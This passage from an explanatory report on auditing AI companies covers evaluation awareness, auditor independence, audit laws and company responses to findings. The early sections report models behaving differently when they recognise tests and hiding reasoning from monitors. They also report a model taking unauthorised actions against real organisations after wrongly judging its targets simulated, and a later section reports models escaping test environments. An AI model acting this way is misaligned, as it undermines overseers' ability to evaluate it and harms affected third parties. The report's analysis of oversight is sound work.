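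Some of the 40 could involve suspicion the model had but didn't write down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. As models do more without writing it down, auditors can rely less on written reasoning to find out what a model has noticed. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

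### Behaving differently because of it

A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem for the auditor only if it changes how the model behaves. The evidence that models recognise tests is clearer than the evidence on whether this changes their behaviour.

Anthropic tried to measure whether Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested was connected to its choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of its behavioural audit, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or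 by how much. This is a serious gap, because readers can't tell from the 43% figure whether to expect more misbehaviour in real use.

A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In AISI's July 2026 cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model thought its targets were simulated. That seems right, since the model's mistake did not protect the real people affected by the original test.

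Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but AISI (2026) found that they also mentioned being in a test more often. Either better training or greater awareness of being tested could explain the improvement. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI also could not rule out that awareness had changed the results in tests of whether models would undermine safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

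An auditor could help settle such disagreements by giving a model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. If the model broke a rule in 2 of 200 cases with the signs and 12 of 200 without them, the formula from the hiring example would give a z of about 2.7, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the rates were similar, the auditor would need to check whether the model had recognised both versions as tests. If it had, the result would show nothing about its behaviour in real use.

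### Making tests more representative

The available remedies address different problems, so an auditor will usually need more than one.

| Remedy | If the service runs a different model | If the provider chose a favourable version | If the model behaves differently under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced sampling | Can detect it, given reference answers | Shows how the version on sale scores | Helps little if the requests resemble tests |
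| Verified model identity | Gives the strongest evidence | Confirms which version is running | Doesn't help |
| Realistic tests | Don't help | Don't help | Make recognition less likely |
| Checks on production traffic | Show what customers received | Show how the version on sale performs | Give the most direct evidence |

In unannounced sampling, the auditor sends requests to the public service at times the provider doesn't know in advance. The provider could agree to this in the audit contract without learning the dates. At the prices Gao and colleagues paid, an auditor could afford to sample every week. As with the monthly checks of the hiring assistant, the threshold has to allow for the number of tests, and the auditor should repeat any failed test before reporting it.

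An auditor can verify a model's identity with hardware instead of statistics. The service runs inside a secure enclave, and the chip confirms which software and weights are loaded. The auditor can then check that these are the ones in the audit. Cai and colleagues measured how much the enclave slowed a small Llama model. With 64 requests at once, the system produced less than 3% less text per second, although users waited about 16% longer for the first word.

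This overhead seems low enough for most services, but providers have to agree to use the method, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A purely mathematical proof wouldn't require that trust, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Neither method detects changes to filters and instructions outside the part it verifies.

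Realistic tests are meant to make a model less likely to suspect that it is being tested. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The site advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. Giving a model access to the real world makes a test most realistic, but that access is why AISI's July test caused trouble. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. Auditors therefore have to build convincing imitations of real settings, and will probably have to improve them as models get better at noticing flaws.

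To check production traffic, the auditor examines a random sample of what customers asked and what the model did. These exchanges come from real use, although the model may still classify them as tests. Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as an API's behaviour, and periodic deeper audits of things that change slowly, such as governance. They also want reviews after major releases and incidents.

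As in the Utah pilot, such checks find rare failures slowly, and only after they have happened. Requests for help with a biological weapon may be so rare that even a large sample contains none, so the auditor would still have to send the model such requests to find out how it would respond.

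## Auditors, their independence and the rules that require audits

Mökander and colleagues leave open who should carry out the checks described so far, although they think an audit can only be as good as the institution that delivers it. They list five ways to organise independent auditors, each with a long history in another industry.

### Five ways to organise auditors

| Arrangement | Example elsewhere | Nearest example in AI | Who pays |
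|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Accounting firms | Accenture at Anthropic | The provider |
| Government agency | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The UK's AI Security Institute | Government, industry or both |
| Industry body | British Safety Council | Frontier Model Forum, which doesn't audit | Member companies |
| Non-profit | Rainforest Alliance, which audits forestry | METR | Public grants and donations |
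| International organisation | International Atomic Energy Agency | A network of government AI institutes, which doesn't inspect companies | Member countries |

A private audit firm competes for clients, which pushes it to keep up with a fast-changing technology. It also needs good relations with the companies it audits, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Accenture, a consulting firm, agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will test and attack models, assess alignment and check safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

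Accenture also gains from Anthropic's success through a joint business group, announced in December 2025, to bring Claude to large firms, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want AI companies to avoid evaluators that the companies own or govern, that do other significant business with them, or that accept payment contingent on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, regardless of the quality of its work.

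A government agency could apply one standard to every provider without depending on any of them for income. The FDA does this for medicines, and some researchers have called for an "FDA for algorithms". Mökander and colleagues warn that such an agency might slow innovation and delay releases. The UK's AI Security Institute has technical staff comparable to a regulator's, but companies give it access voluntarily and it doesn't license models. Foreign buyers may also distrust a national agency. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published unfavourable test results for DeepSeek, a Chinese customer could reasonably have asked whether the center would have been as hard on an American model.

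No industry body audits AI providers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members fund it to develop safety practices, but it doesn't check whether they follow them. In their 2024 chapter, Mökander and colleagues recommend that providers eventually fund an independent body to conduct or commission all three kinds of audit. If that body assigned the auditors, no provider could choose a lenient one. The providers might still agree on undemanding standards, since each would have to meet them.

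Non-profits have done much of the best-known work so far. In October 2026, six employees of the non-profit METR began working at Anthropic with access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, a change METR had wanted since its review of the Opus 4.6 risk report. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

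A non-profit that takes no fee still depends on the company for access. For example, some of the wording in the Hugging Face report was chosen partly to keep companies willing to admit outsiders. Donors can also change their minds about funding it, and six people can examine only a small part of a company like Anthropic.

An international organisation would have the widest legitimacy but take the longest to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors can enter nuclear sites because governments have signed treaties allowing it. Government AI institutes from several countries formed a network in 2024 and have run joint tests, but the network has no inspectors and no right to enter a company. An agreement between the United States and China would probably need something stronger than this network.

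An auditor's independence may depend less on its legal form than on who selects it and who can end its contract. For example, a private firm that a regulator assigns could be more independent than a non-profit that a provider invites.

### When the company chooses its auditor

Enron, a US energy company, hid enormous debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved its books, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work. These fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but losing Enron would have been a disaster for the Houston partners who ran the account.

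Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes independence a condition for the company's evaluators, who shouldn't hold equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally. Andersen would have met the condition on financial dependence if that were measured against its total revenue. A better test would be whether anyone's salary or promotion depends on keeping the client.

An auditor can have a financial incentive to soften an unfavourable report. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a provider and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If an unfavourable report lost it the client, the firm would lose $20 million in fees. If it softened the report, it might face a 5% risk of exposure, which would lose it $100 million through lawsuits and departing clients. The expected loss from softening is therefore $5 million. A firm that thought only of money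 would be honest if the risk of exposure rose above 20%, or if an unfavourable report couldn't lose it the contract.

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, cites Andersen's collapse as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. The threat of collapse ought to keep other firms careful, but it didn't prevent the audit failure at Wirecard, a German payments company. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. EY, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts for about a decade. The money was supposedly in trustee accounts in Asia, and for several years EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without confirming the balances directly with the bank.

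Better rules on fees might not have prevented this, because the auditors also accepted evidence that their client could influence. AI auditors often do the same. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, relied on records from OpenAI. An auditor of a provider's computing use could request the cloud supplier's own records, which the provider would find harder to falsify.

### How well the remedies work

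Brundage and colleagues propose several protections for auditors' independence and competence. Enron and Wirecard provide a test of most of them.

Accreditation would set a minimum standard of skill for auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers, with endorsements for specialities. Accreditation would help in a field where almost anyone can claim to be an AI auditor, but it would not guarantee good audits, since Andersen and EY both had every licence they needed. Strict entry requirements could also exclude small non-profits when there are already few qualified evaluators.

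Disclosure is easy and can start at once. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, which the letter's signatories cite as an example. Readers who know about an auditor's other business can decide how far to discount the findings. However, Enron had published Andersen's audit and consulting fees months before it collapsed, and the disclosure changed neither the auditors' incentives nor their conclusions.

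Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between an auditor and a company it audits. After Enron, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer had worked on that audit at the firm within the past year. The EU has comparable rules for auditors of very large online platforms. An auditor can't audit a platform if it sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept fees that depend on the result.

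AI policy experts change jobs often, so a long ban on such moves would exclude many of them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and a dozen co-writers, 2026) advises California on carrying out its AI safety law. By the time it was published, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the state office that receives reports of AI incidents, and one adviser had joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but they show how small the pool of experts is. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between auditors and AI companies, which would shrink the pool further for a while.

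Changing who pays the auditor has the best experimental support. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. They later added bonuses for accuracy. The auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

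The researchers introduced the changes together, so the separate effect of the payment method is unknown. The re-checks also depended on a measurement that another person could repeat. That is possible for a benchmark score or an impact ratio, but much harder for a judgement about a company's safety culture. Assigning and paying auditors centrally would still suit AI audits better than the present arrangement, in which a provider can decline to renew the contract of an auditor who embarrasses it.

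Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Sarbanes-Oxley created. The Board's inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Without such inspections, though, the public would know little about these failures.

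Germany already had an audit oversight body when Wirecard collapsed in 2020, but the body did not penalise Wirecard's auditor, EY, until 2023. It then fined EY €500,000 and barred the firm from taking on new audits of listed companies for two years. An AI company might replace its main model several times in three years, so an AI oversight body would need to re-check audits while the models are still in use.

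### Which laws require an audit

A law can require a company to undergo an audit, or only to disclose whether outsiders have assessed it. A company that has never let in an auditor can comply with a disclosure law by saying so. Most of the American rules in force in December 2026 required only disclosure. New York City's Local Law 144, which required audits of hiring tools, was an exception.

| Rule | Level it reaches | Duty concerning outsiders | Status in December 2026 |
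|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Application | Outside assessment for some products, self-assessment for most | Applies in stages |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model, and partly the company | No routine audit, but the European Commission can evaluate a model | In force |
| EU code of practice | Company and model | Outside tests of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Voluntary |
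| California SB 53 | Company and model | Disclose the use of outside evaluators | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Company and model | Disclosure, following California's approach | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company, and models through its safety framework | Undergo an independent audit every year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |

The EU AI Act regulates applications according to risk. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 43 lets most providers do the assessment themselves. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules, which the Act had scheduled for August 2026.

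The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to hire an auditor. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, who can request access to the source code. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

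The code of practice gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Providers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders test each model for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. While evaluators are scarce, the second exception could excuse many models from outside testing.

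California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The main duties in its successor, SB 53, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties, and report the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess each new model for catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify", because companies design their own safety practices and public bodies can check their claims.

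New York's amended RAISE Act, S.8828, uses the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the California and New York laws with parts of the EU Act as rules under which developers assess risks and disclose how they manage them.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and on how companies report, keep and publish the results. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate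 frontier AI*, 2026), but the audits start a year later.

In the three-level proposal's terms, the Illinois audit is mainly a compliance audit of the company. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which requires it to write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that promised demanding tests would therefore be easier to fault than one that promised vague ones. The law doesn't require audits of customers' applications, such as the insurer's medical chatbot.

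Developers in Illinois must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They could help auditors decide what to examine, if the state shares them.

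Other new laws regulate the auditors. Transparency Coalition reports that California's AB 1405 sets up a state registry and prohibits anyone outside it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Under a companion law, SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups on standards for these auditors. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing. A registry would help buyers avoid unqualified firms, but a broad definition of an audit could hinder researchers who test products without an invitation, whom safe harbours are meant to protect.

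### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The six companies promised to bring in auditors before any state requires them to. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that a company needs: controls over its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outsider who assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports and ensure that problems get fixed.

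The accord covers the company and its models, but not products that other firms build on those models. It also allows the outside reviewer to be an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could choose a narrow evaluation instead of a full audit.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The statement, quoted in the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post), says that companies "will aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee by the same date, so the meeting date is only a target.

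The order of these dates is odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to be audited against. The companies also write those standards themselves. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow test with no end date.

The accord has no penalties either. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, a company that broke its promise would mainly risk embarrassment, although one that falsely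 advertised an audit might face a case for deceiving consumers.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. She is right about the gap, but she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favoured accredited assessors. Her proposals include minimum qualifications, published methods and independent quality checks.

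Other audit firms have a similar interest. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who cut corners. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) at EY advise directors to oversee AI more actively. EY sells both auditing and advice on AI governance. Both firms have relevant expertise, but non-profits and academics may see less need for accounting-style credentials.

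### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Companies can already buy one well-established form of assurance, certification to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation decides which activities to include, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls, and regularly reviews whether they work. A separate certification body examines the organisation's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. It normally returns every year and repeats the full assessment after three years.

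The certificate attests that the organisation's management system met the standard, within a stated scope, when the assessors examined it. A buyer should read the scope first, because it may leave out the product they want to use. The certificate doesn't show that a model is safe, truthful or hard to attack, that anyone else would accept the risks the company accepted, or that the company complies with the EU AI Act, which relies on separate European standards.

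Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, Desai's firm. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has since reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. These cases show why a certificate can't replace a model audit. They don't show that the certificate was wrong, since a company with a sound management system can still have incidents and ought to report them. In the three-level proposal, the certificate covers part of a governance audit, mainly the review of procedures and responsibilities.

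### Whether companies act on what auditors find

The follow-up to *Gender Shades* documents one of the clearest cases of companies responding to an audit. In the original study, Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six countries. They published the results, naming the companies, in early 2018. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the companies' newer software and added two companies that the first study had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

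| Company | First audit | Follow-up, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months, and all three did better than Amazon and Kairos. The timing and the size of the gap suggest that publicity made a difference. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos, so they couldn't tell whether those two had also improved. They also hadn't picked the named companies at random, and those companies may have been readier to fix the problem anyway. Developers who knew the test could also have improved their results more on similar photographs than in everyday use.

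The audit was unusually easy to act on because it gave each company one embarrassing number, which anyone with access to the software and the photographs could measure again. Findings about generative models are often harder to reduce to a score, and the evidence that companies respond to them is much weaker.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, November 2026) covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. Casper's team judged that 211 of these were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk.

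The team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases led to binding action.

Companies may have dealt with some of the other 86% of serious findings without saying so. They may keep a fix quiet because describing the weakness would help attackers, or because the fix arrives as part of a new model. They may also fix a problem during a private test, in which case nobody publishes the finding and the study can't count it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether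 the true figure is closer to 14% or 57%.

With a looser definition that counted every safeguard that appeared after a critical report, Casper's team would have credited evaluators with changes the company was already planning. No study of this kind can show what companies would have done without the evaluation, because there is no comparison group. The Gujarat experiment had one, and the factories cut their pollution when the regulator received more truthful reports.

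Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, like those in the food, drug, energy, transport and finance industries. For each significant finding, a regulator could start by giving the provider a deadline to say in writing whether it has fixed the problem, disputes the finding or accepts the risk. The next auditor could then check the answer. If publishing an answer would help attackers, the regulator could keep the details confidential and publish only the number of unresolved findings.
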